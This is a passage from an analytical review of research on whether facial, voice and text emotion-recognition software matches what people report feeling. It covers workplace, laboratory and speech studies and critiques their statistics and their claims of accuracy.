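The nine women and six men worked at a large technology company, most of them in research roles, and took part on a day with no more than two meetings. Everyone had the same model of webcam, mounted on top of the monitor and angled down about 30 degrees. The software ran for 104 hours, about seven per person. Besides emotions, it logged keyboard and mouse activity, switches between windows, and the distance between face and screen. Participants wrote an average of 22 diary entries each, and the comparison uses the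 215 entries that had matching output. The next day, the first author spent about 45 minutes with each participant, going over printed charts of the output marked with the diary entries.

### Three summaries of the output

The simplest summary is the dominant emotion, the label with the highest average probability over five minutes. For 11 of the 15 participants, this was "neutral" in every interval of the day, because people show little on their faces in front of a screen. Kaur and colleagues therefore removed "neutral" and used the strongest of the other seven emotions. This gives more varied results, but they can depend on very weak signals. For example, an interval rated 92% neutral, 4% anger, 3% happiness and 1% sadness counts as anger. With "neutral" removed, negative emotions were dominant more often than positive ones.

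The researchers then devised two measures of their own. An emotion spikes when it rises above that person's average for the day and also reaches a probability of at least 0.20. In symbols, emotion e spikes for person i in interval t if

pᵢ(e, t) > p̄ᵢ(e) and pᵢ(e, t) ≥ 0.20

A baseline emotion is one that the tool detects, at any level, for 90% of the person's day. The researchers removed baseline emotions from the spikes so a constant feature of someone's face would not count as a passing feeling.

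Sadness was a baseline emotion for all nine women but not for most of the men. After setting sadness aside, Kaur and colleagues took the women's spikes of happiness as support for earlier findings that women smile more. But the same pattern would appear if the software scored women's resting faces as slightly sad. Removing an emotion is also a cruder correction than subtracting a resting score, because a woman who became much sadder after lunch could no longer be recorded as having a spike of sadness.

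### How often the output matched the diaries

To compare the two records, the researchers converted both to positive, neutral or negative valence, counting surprise as positive. Dominant emotions matched the diaries in 35.4% of the 215 intervals, and spikes matched them in 36.3%.

Both figures are close to what chance would produce. In the diaries, no valence was significantly more common than the others. If each of the three made up exactly a third of the entries, labels unrelated to the diaries would match them a third of the time, whatever mix of labels the tool produced. The kappa values below are estimates based on this assumption. The rows marked "with activity" include a correction based on the activity log.

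| Summary of the tool's output | Matches out of 215 | Agreement | Estimated kappa | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant emotion | 76 | 35.4% | 0.03 | 192.78 |
| Spikes without baseline emotions | 78 | 36.3% | 0.04 | 75.58 |
| Dominant emotion, with activity | 65 | 30.2% | −0.05 | 20.44 |
| Spikes without baseline emotions, with activity | 126 | 58.6% | 0.38 | 1.86 |

Even if the 215 pairs were independent, the standard error would be about three percentage points, so only the 58.6% figure clearly differs from chance. The most common error with dominant emotions was classing a positive diary entry as neutral or negative. Spikes did better than dominant emotions on positive and neutral entries but worse on negative ones, which matter most to anyone who wants to find unhappy workers.

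Kaur and colleagues read the falling chi-squared values as growing alignment. But between the first and second rows, chi-squared drops by more than half while the number of matches rises by only two. In the third row, both chi-squared and the number of matches fall. This makes sense if the tests compare only the totals, as their two degrees of freedom suggest. A test of association between matched intervals would give a higher value for a closer relationship. At 58.6% agreement and with equally common categories, it would give a chi-squared of about 60, not 1.86. In the last row, the tool and the diaries had similar totals but still disagreed about 89 of the 215 intervals.

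### What the activity log added

The correction that raised agreement to 58.6% came from the interviews. Participants explained that the tool often labeled their emotions as negative when they were absorbed in a task, which they experienced as positive. Kaur and colleagues therefore defined an active state, in which a person used the keyboard or mouse more than their daily average and sat closer to the screen than usual. Whenever the tool's valence rating was negative or neutral during an active state, the researchers changed it to positive.

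This rule could correct a real mistake for someone like the accountant with the spreadsheet. If she is typing a lot and leaning in, her scowl now counts as positive, which fits "focused" if the researchers code that word as positive. But her scowl would also count as positive if she were typing an angry email. In active intervals, the rule changes negative and neutral readings to positive and leaves positive ones as they are, so the face has no influence on the result.

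Agreement rose by 48 matches, and every change behind that increase came from intervals where the activity log overrode the facial output. A fair comparison would include a rule that uses no camera, such as labeling every active interval positive and every other interval neutral. If that rule matched the diaries equally well, the facial output would have added nothing. Kaur and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

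They also devised the correction after seeing the diaries and hearing the interviews, and then scored it on the same 215 intervals. A rule fitted to 15 people's explanations of one day will usually score better on that day's data than on data from new people, so the score in a different office would probably be lower than 58.6%.

The correction helped spikes and harmed dominant emotions, but the reason is unclear. As described, it makes both summaries positive in every active interval, so they must match the diaries equally often there, and the whole gap of 61 matches must come from less active intervals. Kaur and colleagues suggest that spikes resemble the highlights people remember when they fill in a diary. But before the correction, spikes matched only two more entries than dominant emotions did, so this explanation needs to be tested on new data.

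Of the 89 remaining mismatches, 74 involved a neutral label on one side and only 15 were complete reversals. In those 15, the tool classed eight positive entries as negative and seven negative entries as positive. Some of the mismatches involving a neutral label were a side effect of the correction, which raised the number of neutral diary entries that the tool classed as positive from 11 to 28.

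### Why participants still judged the tool accurate

The tool has a stated accuracy of about 87%, and participants judged 183 of the 215 points (85%) to be accurate, yet the tool matched their diaries only about a third of the time. These figures are compatible because they measure different things.

The 87% figure is measured against crowd workers' labels, so it concerns perceived emotion. The 85% figure comes from the interviews, where participants judged the emotion labels and the activity log together. One participant could reconstruct the previous day's to-do list from the activity data alone, which is evidence for the log but not for the emotion labels. Participants had also expected very little, with one predicting "a lot of noise in this data", and Kaur and colleagues caution that pleasant surprise may have made the judgements more generous. The charts already showed the diary entries,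 so people may also have looked for ways to reconcile the two records.

Participants' acceptance of a point as accurate therefore doesn't show that it agreed with their diaries. They judged 183 points accurate, but the dominant emotion matched at 76, so at least 107 of the points they accepted had a different valence from their own entries.

Participants could accept what the tool recorded on their faces but reject the emotion it assigned. The person it often labelled as angry was short and sat far from the monitor, so they spent the day looking up at it. They could see why this looked angry, and added that "even my friends tell me I look angry when I'm working", but said they weren't always angry. The participant whose yawns were labelled as surprise thought the tool was detecting the right signal and wanted to rename it. A third glanced sideways whenever somebody walked past the office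 and suspected that the tool labelled this as contempt.

In each of these cases, the software may have consistently detected a real movement or posture but attached the wrong emotion to it. A worker could correct such a label once, and the correction would keep working if the movement always had the same cause. Someone who yawns when tired but also opens their mouth in surprise would still get some wrong labels.

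The diaries also had gaps. One participant's output showed spikes of surprise that the diary didn't explain. The person then remembered finding a research paper that was highly relevant to their work and forgetting to write it down. Another participant's output showed some happiness after a meeting that had gone very well. The person had not recorded how well it went, and the researchers had guessed that the happiness came from checking social media.

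Kaur and colleagues conclude that neither signal should replace the other. They think the tool's output mainly reflects the expression people project in a given setting, while the diaries imperfectly reflect how people feel. Their evidence against replacing the diaries comes from 215 comparisons, but their evidence against relying on the diaries alone comes from only a few recollections, which the tool's own charts prompted. Those recollections do support a more modest use of the output, which is to remind people of moments they can then describe.

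### Larger studies of people at work

A study of fifteen people on one day is too small to establish how well faces track feelings at work in general. *Advancing the Understanding and Measurement of Workplace Stress in Remote Information Workers* (Morshed, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) followed 46 people at a large technology company for four weeks. About once an hour, participants received a prompt to report how stressed they had been over the past 30 minutes, and they submitted 4,747 reports in total. The study also used their webcams to record facial action units once a second, without converting them into emotions.

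Individual facial movements correlated only weakly with reported stress. Raised cheeks, which usually accompany a smile, correlated with stress at −0.10, and tightened eyelids at 0.08. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation. Stress correlated at 0.55 with how demanding people said their work was, although both answers came from the same questionnaire.

Some of the daily results suggest that reading emotions from these movements could be misleading. People smiled more on days when they complained of too many meetings (a correlation of 0.18). Morshed and colleagues attribute this to meetings being social. A lowered brow, which a facial tool might classify as anger, correlated with losing sleep because of work (also 0.18).

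They also trained a model to sort each person's reports into low and high stress from a combination of facial movements, heart rate estimated from the video, computer use, email, calendars and answers about sleep and eating. They measured its success with the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the periods given a label deserved it) and recall (how many of the periods that deserved it received it):

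F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model scored 78% when its training data included other reports from the same people. It scored 68% with facial movements alone and 72% with the sleep answers alone. For people who were not in the training data, its score fell to 46%, slightly below the 48% from random guessing. After 15 working days of reports from a new person, the model predicted that person's remaining days with a score of 68%.

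The system worked only for people who had already answered hourly questions for weeks, which is a severe problem for a company that wants to install such a system to avoid asking people how they feel. This limitation also makes the untested activity correction in Kaur and colleagues' study look less reliable, since a pattern that holds for one group of workers may not hold for another.

Computer activity logs carry some information about feelings, but perhaps not much. In *TrustmeWatcher*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected repeated self-reports from 17 knowledge workers over a median of 18 workdays each. They trained a model to predict scores for mood, stress, engagement and other states from computer use alone, and tested it on later days. Its mean squared error was 0.78, about 8% lower than the 0.85 they got by predicting each person's own average. They did not test facial output,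 but beating a personal average would be a useful minimum standard for facial tools too, because a model can score well by learning who is usually cheerful without detecting any change of mood.

Otsuka, Sagisaka and colleagues (2023), in *Happiness Detected by the Emotion Cognition System Is Associated with Burnout*, studied 100 employees of a technology trading company in Japan who photographed their own faces at the start and end of their working days. Microsoft's Azure software scored the photographs for emotion, and the employees filled in a burnout questionnaire once a month. People whose faces scored higher for happiness in the first month reported less burnout at the end of that month, with a correlation of −0.30. The relationship became much weaker once the researchers accounted for earlier burnout and other differences, and facial scores from the first month no longer predicted burnout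 two months later.

These correlations are between people's monthly averages, so they do not show whether a person looks happier on better days. Burnout is also a lasting condition, unlike the feelings of the past half-hour. The study is still good evidence that output from facial emotion recognition can contain some information about how people are doing, but a correlation of −0.30 would be far too weak for judging any one employee.

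People who looked more surprised in the first month tended to report more burnout, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.33 across the three questionnaires. This is some evidence against Kaur and colleagues' assumption that surprise is a positive feeling at work, since a positive feeling would more likely go with less burnout. Yawning or tired faces could explain the correlation, but Otsuka and colleagues did not investigate the cause. In the second period, surprise scores were much lower and had no significant correlation with burnout, so a few unusual faces may have produced the earlier result.

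### Anger on working faces

If software mistakes concentration for anger, offices should appear angrier than they are. *WELD* (Sun, 2025) describes the largest collection of workplace emotion-recognition data among these studies, with 733,780 records of 49 people at a Chinese technology organisation over 30 months. A commercial emotion-recognition model analysed images from four ceiling cameras. It gave anger an average probability of 0.194, about four times the share of anger that Sun cites for two standard collections of face pictures. People with downturned mouths or thick brows received the highest anger scores.

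Sun concludes that the software reads anger into neutral Asian faces because its developers calibrated it on Western ones. That is plausible, but the study had no other group in the same office for comparison, and the model had received further training on Asian faces. The cameras also pointed down from the ceiling, an angle that could change how a brow appears. Concentration is another possible cause. Nobody asked the workers how they felt, so the study can't separate these explanations or show how much of the anger it detected was false.

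The system nevertheless agreed well with human judges. Two people trained in facial coding labelled 1,000 frames, and their labels matched the system's 88.2% of the time (kappa = 0.84). Sun lists the three most common errors, and confusing neutral with angry is not among them. But the system can give a face a raised probability of anger and still label it "neutral", so checking only the top labels may miss a bias that appears when a researcher averages the probabilities.

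A software upgrade accounted for 7.6% of the variation in recorded daily valence, while the day of the week accounted for 3.3%. A manager who followed the office's average without knowing about the upgrade could easily have mistaken its effect for a change in morale.

Some researchers avoid the problem by claiming only to measure expressions. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* uses facial analysis software to study how expressions pass between two people on a call, and treats the software's output as a measure of outward appearance, which may differ from what either person feels.

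### Giving a model the whole scene

A lowered brow may be ambiguous in a picture cropped to the face but easier to interpret if the picture also shows the person painting a small piece of wood. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) tested whether vision-language models could use this kind of context. They used 36 short videos of people building and painting a bird feeder while a robot handed them materials. Sixty online annotators described in their own words the emotions they saw, with at least three annotators for each video. The researchers asked two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 for similar descriptions. For comparison, they also combined DeepFace, a conventional facial tool, with software that lists the objects in a picture.

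To compare the descriptions, they used another model to turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two texts a and b is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.860 against the annotators, and the conventional combination scored 0.771.

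Part of the gap comes from the form of the answers, not from context. The conventional software produced fragments such as "neutral person, scissors, chair", while Gemini and the annotators wrote sentences. When Hong and colleagues made Gemini choose one emotion from DeepFace's list, its emotion labels scored 0.808 and DeepFace's scored 0.799, a difference that was not statistically significant. The list of objects alone, with no emotion word, scored 0.771. A high similarity score can therefore reflect a shared description of the scene.

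Hong and colleagues also scored how positive or negative the wording was, on a scale from −1 to 1. The conventional output was on average 0.432 more negative than the annotators' descriptions, and they infer that it often misread focused or contented people as being in a negative state. Some of the gap may not come from such misreadings, because "neutral" is less positive than "content" but doesn't mistake a contented person for an angry one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.583 more positive than the annotators. Hong and colleagues count this as better alignment, but perfect agreement would be 0, so Gemini was further off on this measure. It may tend to make people sound too pleased.

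In a second study, 40 people assembled bags of sweets while another robot brought the supplies. To provoke a reaction, the robot twice stopped too far away. After each delivery, participants wrote one or two sentences about what they were feeling. Gemini 2.5 Flash described the videos, and its descriptions had a similarity of 0.693 to the participants' own.

Hong and colleagues think the score most likely dropped from 0.860 to 0.693 because the model, like an outside observer, has no access to what people feel. The explanation is reasonable, but the two scores are only loosely comparable because the studies involved different people, tasks and robots, and the second included deliberate failures. Participants also wrote their reports after the delivery had ended, when they might have forgotten or reinterpreted their first reaction.

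Participants also answered a different question from Gemini and the annotators. Participants were asked about themselves, while Gemini and the annotators were asked nearly the same question about what emotions "the human is expressing", so they were likely to describe a person in a scene. A participant's "A bit annoyed" and an observer's "The person appears mildly frustrated as the robot stops" could describe the same feeling and still receive a lower similarity score than two observers' sentences about the same scene.

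In one condition, the robot adapted its apology to the emotion Gemini had described, and 31 of the 40 participants preferred this to a fixed apology. But their preference is poor evidence that Gemini's descriptions were right. The average similarity between Gemini's descriptions and participants' own was 0.697 for those who preferred the adapted apology and 0.678 for those who did not, which is not a significant difference.

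A direct test would ask participants and outside observers similarly worded questions about the same clips. If the model still matched the observers much better, the difference in viewpoint would be the most likely reason.

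## How well does facial software track felt emotion outside the office?

Researchers in a laboratory can fix the lighting and camera angle and choose what people react to, which should help facial software. The software sometimes does better there than it did in Kaur and colleagues' office study, but its results range from nearly perfect to little better than guessing, depending largely on what counts as the correct answer. It does best at naming expressions that people made on instruction. Its results are lower and vary far more when the correct answer is what people say they felt.

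### Posed faces

Much of this research uses FaceReader. In 2019, *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader* tested version 7 on 480 video clips of 80 people copying pictures of six emotions. They had practised in a mirror and repeated each expression until it matched the picture. The software named the intended emotion in 79% of the clips, compared with 17% for guessing. It recognised every happy face but only 51% of the fearful ones, mistaking about a third of fearful faces for surprise. Calibrating the software to each person's neutral face raised its overall accuracy only to 80%.

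The same study compared the software's coding of action units with that of certified human coders. For 11 of the 20 units, the software's F1 score was above 0.70, the level of agreement that human coders need for certification. It was good at detecting a lowered brow (0.86) and poor at detecting tightened lips (0.42). Agreement on the strength of movements varied more. For the lowered brow in angry faces, the software's intensity scores correlated with the human coders' at only 0.30.

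Some of the low scores come from how the software was compared with human coders. The coders examined one still picture from the peak of each expression, while the software's score was its highest value in the whole clip. The software detected closed eyes in 355 clips and the coders found them in one, probably because most people blinked at some point.

Newer versions of FaceReader score higher on posed faces. Its maker, Noldus, reports that version 10 correctly classifies 98.7% of the expressions in one standard collection and 97.2% in another. Version 6 averaged 88% on the same two. Version 10 makes so few errors on these collections that they are no longer much use for measuring further improvement.

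Other tools have done worse on harder material. In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) found that the eight tools correctly classified between 48% and 62% of 937 videos, and did worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. A likely reason is that posed faces are closer to the textbook combinations of action units, as Krumhuber et al. (2020) found across 14 databases in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*. Human observers also judged the posed faces more accurately, though they found them less natural.

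Facial movements are also harder to code when people are not copying a picture. Spontaneous movements tend to be weaker, and people may turn away from the camera or cover part of the face, according to *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*. Salas Cáceres, Lorenzo Navarro and colleagues (2026) write that researchers and companies often use FaceReader 9 off the shelf, although few people have examined how well it works in uncontrolled settings.

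### Muscle activity and skin conductance

Researchers can't check software's reading of a spontaneous reaction against an instruction to show a particular emotion, so they often compare it with signals from the body. Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin and can detect contractions too weak to see. The most relevant muscles here are the one that pulls up the corners of the mouth and the one that draws the eyebrows together. Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become more active, which happens during both pleasant and unpleasant excitement.

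Höfling, Gerdes and colleagues (2020), in *Read My Face*, recorded these signals from 43 students while FaceReader 7 analysed their faces. The students looked at 60 photographs for three seconds each, 24 of them pleasant (such as animals and babies), 24 unpleasant (such as mutilations and people grieving) and 12 neutral. They then went through the pictures again and rated how each one made them feel.

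FaceReader calculates valence as the intensity of pleasant emotion minus the intensity of unpleasant emotion. This score separated pleasant pictures from neutral ones about as well as the muscle recordings did, with effect sizes (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) of 0.54 for the software and 0.56 for the recordings. The muscle recordings separated unpleasant pictures from neutral ones equally well (0.56), but the software hardly did (0.14).

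The software also registered reactions late. The muscles responded differently to the three kinds of picture within the first second, but the software's scores didn't differ until the third second. A researcher who uses it with a fast-moving film could easily attribute a reaction to the wrong scene.

Höfling and colleagues then averaged each signal over all the students, picture by picture, and correlated the averages with the ratings:

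| | Reported valence | Reported arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Software: valence | 0.63 | −0.02 |
| Muscle activity | 0.78 | −0.27 |
| Software: arousal | −0.48 | 0.27 |
| Skin conductance | −0.13 | 0.40 |

The software's valence score did well in this table mostly because of the pleasant pictures. Among those pictures alone, it correlated with the ratings at 0.51, slightly higher than the 0.41 for muscle activity. Among the unpleasant pictures, its correlation was −0.07, compared with 0.58 for muscle activity. The score could therefore show that students preferred a baby to a mutilated body, but not which of two unpleasant pictures they found worse.

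In this experiment, mentioned earlier, FaceReader's arousal score failed Campbell and Fiske's test. FaceReader bases this score on total facial movement, and Höfling and colleagues suggest that unpleasant reactions involve a more complex set of muscles. An excited person whose face stays still would get a low score. Skin conductance correlated only moderately with reported arousal, but it had no significant relationship with valence.

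Electrodes have also outperformed other tools in more recent tests. *Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding* found in 2023 that the smile signals of FaceReader, OpenFace and Py-Feat correlated with muscle activity but were less sensitive and less accurate than the electrodes. In *Measuring facial mimicry*, Westermann, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) showed 33 people videos of joyful and angry faces and compared their muscle activity with the output of Affdex, another commercial tool. According to Shepelenko and colleagues' summary, Affdex registered joy late and missed the frown-muscle activity that went with anger.

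In all these comparisons, the software had to read faces with electrodes on them, which may have made it look worse than it is.

### Electrodes, baselines and self-reports

Shepelenko and colleagues tested that possibility in a 2026 study of people looking at pictures of dogs. They filmed two groups, matched for age and sex. In one group, 43 people wore electrodes over the frown and smile muscles, held on with skin-coloured tape that covered 10 to 12 square centimetres of the face. The 45 people in the other group wore none. Both groups viewed the same 32 pictures for six seconds each, and FaceReader 8 analysed their faces. Participants later saw the pictures again and rated their valence and arousal on nine-point scales. The group without electrodes also rated six separate emotions.

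When the researchers averaged the scores for each picture, the software's valence scores correlated with reported valence at 0.46 in the group with electrodes and 0.87 in the group without. The groups' own ratings were almost the same, so the pictures seem to have affected them similarly. In the group with electrodes, frown-muscle activity correlated with reported valence at −0.87, so these people were also reacting with their faces, but the software evidently missed much of this activity.

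The electrodes and tape probably explain most of the gap, but the groups differed in other ways. Four people in the electrode group wore glasses and two had short beards, while nobody in the other group had either. The software also analysed five frames a second for the electrode group and ten for the other.

This result makes the earlier failure on unpleasant pictures harder to interpret. Höfling and colleagues argued that their electrodes left the eyebrows and cheeks free to move, but even a visible eyebrow may be harder for software to read with an electrode above it. In the group without electrodes, the software followed reported valence well even though people rated 23 of the 32 pictures as unpleasant. But that study also used a newer version of FaceReader, different pictures and a longer viewing time than the older study, so it is unclear how much the electrodes contributed to the earlier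 failure.

The software's arousal score did not correlate significantly with reported arousal in either group. Removing the electrodes did not help, which suggests that the problem is how FaceReader calculates the score.

Baseline correction, which here used the second before each picture appeared, had a smaller effect than the electrodes. These are the correlations with self-reports in the group without electrodes:

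| | Without baseline correction | With baseline correction |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Happiness | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Sadness | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Anger | Not significant | 0.60 |
| Fear, disgust, surprise, arousal | Not significant | Not significant |

The improvement was statistically significant for valence but not for happiness. In practical terms, the correction helped most with anger, because without it the software's anger score had no detectable relationship with reported anger. This is consistent with the problem of resting faces that look slightly angry.

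The correlations for sadness and anger do not show that the software could distinguish between them. People looking at injured or homeless dogs probably felt several unpleasant emotions at once. Frown muscle activity alone correlated at 0.86 or more with reported sadness, anger, fear and disgust, so a score that registered only frowning could correlate with any of them. To test whether the software's anger score measures anger specifically, researchers would need pictures that make people angry without making them sad.

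The ratings also have limits. They came from the second viewing, while the software analysed the first, and some people may have reported what they thought they should feel about an injured dog.

The best results in these studies come from unobstructed faces and from measures of happiness or overall valence. They also depend on pictures that differ greatly in how they make people feel. The dog pictures' average ratings ran from 1.9 to 7.5 on the nine-point scale, and a correlation is usually higher over such a wide range than over the smaller changes in feeling of an ordinary day.

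### Discomfort without a fearful face

A safety system would most need to detect fear, and the evidence that facial software can do so is poor. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) put 32 people in a moving driving simulator as passengers of an automated car. The passengers rated their comfort from 0 to 10 by turning a knob. Their comfort fell most when the car drove in its more aggressive style and had to stop for a pedestrian.

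The researchers analysed 24 people's faces during this drive. For 15 of them, the software returned "neutral" throughout. Of the nine who showed any reaction, eight looked happy and four looked surprised (some showed both). Fear was never the dominant emotion and received 0.19% of the total probability over all frames.

The software's known weakness at recognising fear cannot explain the result, because van Elburg and colleagues watched the videos themselves and found no visible reactions that it had missed. The smiles may have come from relief or amusement, since participants' comfort recovered after the car stopped and many said they had enjoyed the experience. A system that treated the smiles as approval of the car's driving would have been wrong.

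Most of the facial reactions also faded when people went through the same drive again. Only one person showed the same reaction at the same strength, although the comfort ratings stayed fairly consistent. The facial reactions may have reflected surprise at a new event more than discomfort. Skin conductance did distinguish the aggressive driving style from the calm one, though it responds much the same way to fear, motion sickness and mental effort.

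Facial software can disagree with what people say they feel even in conversation, when people often use their faces. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each talked with a robot twice, for about five minutes each time. After each conversation, they reported which emotion they had felt, most often happiness (14 of 40 conversations), calmness (9) or attention (8). The facial tool labelled 25 of the 40 conversations as disgust or anger, including five of the eight in which people reported attention, which it labelled "disgust".

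Dragut and colleagues report that the tool was 23.8% accurate, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They excluded reports of feelings that the tool had no label for. The 16.7% implies six possible labels, and removing the reports of calmness, attention and neutrality leaves 21. The tool was therefore right about five of the 21, where guessing would get three or four. Across all 40 conversations, it was right in 12.5%.

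The researchers think people kept a "poker face" because they were concentrating or found it unnatural to talk to a machine. The tool's short list of labels, apparently without "neutral" or "attentive", probably also made its readings less accurate.

Human observers may not do much better than software when a face shows so little. *DYNEMO* (Tcherkassof et al., 2013) describes a collection of videos of 358 ordinary people who did tasks designed to provoke emotions and then reported their feelings. Researchers later had 1,383 observers judge 232 of the videos, and ran the same videos through Affdex. Both the observers and the software were poor at inferring what people had reported, and the reports were only weakly consistent with the expressions. If observers also fail, a tool that copied their judgements perfectly would still be a poor guide to what people feel.

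### From group averages to one person

The correlation of 0.87 in Shepelenko and colleagues' study is compatible with these failures. The researchers averaged the software's scores and the self-reports across the group for each picture before correlating them, so the result shows how closely the averages tracked each other across pictures, not how well the software tracked each person's feelings. The same caution applies when researchers correlate a film audience's average facial score with its average rating, scene by scene.

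Averaging removes much of what makes individuals differ. Suppose each picture moves everyone's facial score and self-report in the same direction. Each person's score and report also contain a personal part, and these personal parts are unrelated to each other. If the pictures contribute a variance of s² to each record and the personal parts contribute t², the correlation between averages over n people is

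r(averages) = s² / (s² + t²/n)

When responses are averaged over 45 people, the correlation can be 0.87 even if t² is 6.7 times as large as s². With the same ratio, the correlation for single responses (n = 1) is only 0.13, and it comes entirely from differences between the pictures. Among people looking at the same picture, the person with the saddest face is no more likely than anyone else to report feeling sad.

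The real data may contain more information about individuals than this invented case, but the published correlations cannot show how much. The frown-muscle activity of the people with electrodes correlated at −0.83 with the software's valence scores for the other group, but at only −0.48 with its scores for their own group. One person's frowning doesn't measure what a stranger feels, so the stronger correlation must come from the pictures that both groups saw.

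Averages are still the right evidence for some purposes. A charity could use the average facial responses of 45 viewers to learn which of 32 pictures moves people most, but not to identify which viewer was upset by the ninth picture.

One way to check claims about individuals is to test whether facial data predicts their emotions better than knowing what they were watching. In one experiment in *FRAME VR* (2026), 45 adults watched 14 film clips in a virtual-reality headset that tracked their facial movements, and reported an emotion after each clip. A classifier given only the timeline of the films predicted the reported emotions better than the model that used the face. The task was unusually hard for the facial model because the viewers were told to hide their feelings, but people in meetings and shops often do that without being told.

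A more direct approach is to calculate a separate correlation for each person. *An Artificial Intelligence Model for Sensing Affective Valence and Arousal* did this for 23 people, comparing second-by-second ratings of valence and arousal with the scores of FaceReader 9 and of a new model. The average correlation was clearly above zero for both tools and did not differ significantly between them. This is better evidence that software can follow changes within a person than any correlation between group averages. The result for arousal is also more encouraging than those from the picture studies.

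The results still varied from person to person. The average correlation was between 1.07 and 1.65 standard deviations above zero, depending on the tool and the scale. If the correlations follow a normal distribution, between 5% and 14% of people would show no positive relationship. Identifying them would require collecting their ratings as well.

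## Do voice and text models come closer to what people report?

People working silently at a screen may show little on their faces, but they usually reveal more about their feelings when they speak or write. Speech and text models can use this to track, to a limited extent, people's reports of how pleasant their feelings are. In unscripted speech, however, the models' arousal scores are almost unrelated to the speakers' own ratings.

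### Speech models and speakers' own ratings

El-Tawil and colleagues trained three models on part of a collection of 151,654 podcast segments that outside listeners had rated for emotion. WavLM (2021) uses sound, while Longformer (2020) and ModernBERT (2024) use transcripts. The researchers then tested the models on speech from other people, who had rated their own valence and arousal. The speech came from MuSE, which has 273 unscripted monologues, and IEMOCAP, whose acted conversations supplied 2,411 short segments with self-ratings.

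The table shows concordance correlation coefficients (CCCs), where 1 is perfect agreement. For the models, it gives the highest score among the three. For the annotators in MuSE, it uses the average of their ratings over each monologue.

| | MuSE: arousal | MuSE: valence | IEMOCAP: arousal | IEMOCAP: valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and annotators | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Model and speakers | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
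| Annotators and speakers | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

In MuSE, the sound model matched the annotators' arousal ratings fairly well (CCC 0.48), but its CCC with the speakers' own ratings was only 0.03. The annotators did no better, so a model that copied them perfectly would also have failed to predict the speakers' ratings. For valence, the best model came nearly as close to the speakers (0.32) as the annotators did (0.35), so imitating annotators better would bring little improvement on speech like this. It could help a great deal for valence in IEMOCAP, where the annotators' CCC with the speakers was 0.78 and the model's was only 0.42.

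Using a general-purpose language model did not change this conclusion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, released in August 2025, scored 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for arousal on the MuSE transcripts without any training on emotion labels.

### Ratings at the time and ratings on rewatching

El-Tawil and colleagues think self-ratings are closer to annotators' ratings in IEMOCAP than in MuSE because IEMOCAP speakers rated themselves while rewatching their recordings, whereas MuSE speakers did so right after talking. A speaker who has just finished talking can base her rating on a racing heart or a worry she never mentioned, but the physical feeling has gone by the time she watches the recording. This could affect arousal ratings most, since people can feel tense and still sound calm.

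MuSE speakers also gave a single rating for each monologue, though their feelings could change during it. IEMOCAP's actors were trying to make an emotion visible and audible.

Deliberate expression may be enough to produce close agreement, even without rewatching. In *MAJIC* (2026), a speech study, participants answered prompts designed to make them express particular emotions and reported their emotional state after each question. Three graduate students labelled a small subset of the recordings, and their labels correlated with the participants' reports at 0.93. People who have just followed a prompt to sound sad are likely to sound sad and to report sadness, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary conversation.

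If rewatching makes people rate themselves more as an observer would, self-ratings made after rewatching may be poor training data for predicting what people felt at the time. El-Tawil and colleagues further trained their podcast models on the IEMOCAP self-ratings and retested them on MuSE. Longformer's CCC for valence rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.34, but the sound model's fell from 0.26 to 0.04. They attribute the fall to the acting in IEMOCAP. The highest CCC for arousal after this training was 0.13.

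### When the subject matters to the speaker

The models did much better when people talked about something important to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B score each sample from 1 to 5 for personal significance, considering, for example, whether the speaker was describing something real or hypothetical. They checked a random 10% of the scores by hand for obvious errors. These are the CCCs between the same model's valence predictions and the speakers' own ratings:

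| Estimated significance | MuSE | IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

For samples scored 1 or 2, the models' CCCs fell to around zero in MuSE and about 0.25 in IEMOCAP.

A speaker describing her father's illness probably gives clearer clues to her feelings than one describing a film she half remembers. But nobody asked the speakers how much each subject mattered to them. The language model may have given high scores to samples with clear emotional content, which would also be the easiest for it to rate. Two of the models trained on annotators' labels also did well on the MuSE samples scored 5, so the result does not depend entirely on using the same model to score the samples and rate their emotion.

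Another possible explanation is that important subjects produce more extreme ratings. Suppose a model's prediction is always the speaker's rating plus a random error. If the ratings have a standard deviation of s and the errors a standard deviation of e, then

CCC = 2s² / (2s² + e²)

On a scale from 0 to 1, with e = 0.2, the CCC is 0.33 when s is 0.1 and 0.82 when s is 0.3. The errors are the same size in both cases, but they lower the CCC less when some speakers feel wonderful and others terrible. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but this does not rule out the explanation. If some significant subjects were very pleasant and others very unpleasant, they would cancel out in the correlation.

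A developer could use a significance score to decide when to place some trust in a valence prediction. They would first have to test the cut-off on new speakers, because the 273 monologues are spread over five levels, with only about 55 per level on average.

### Social media posts and their authors

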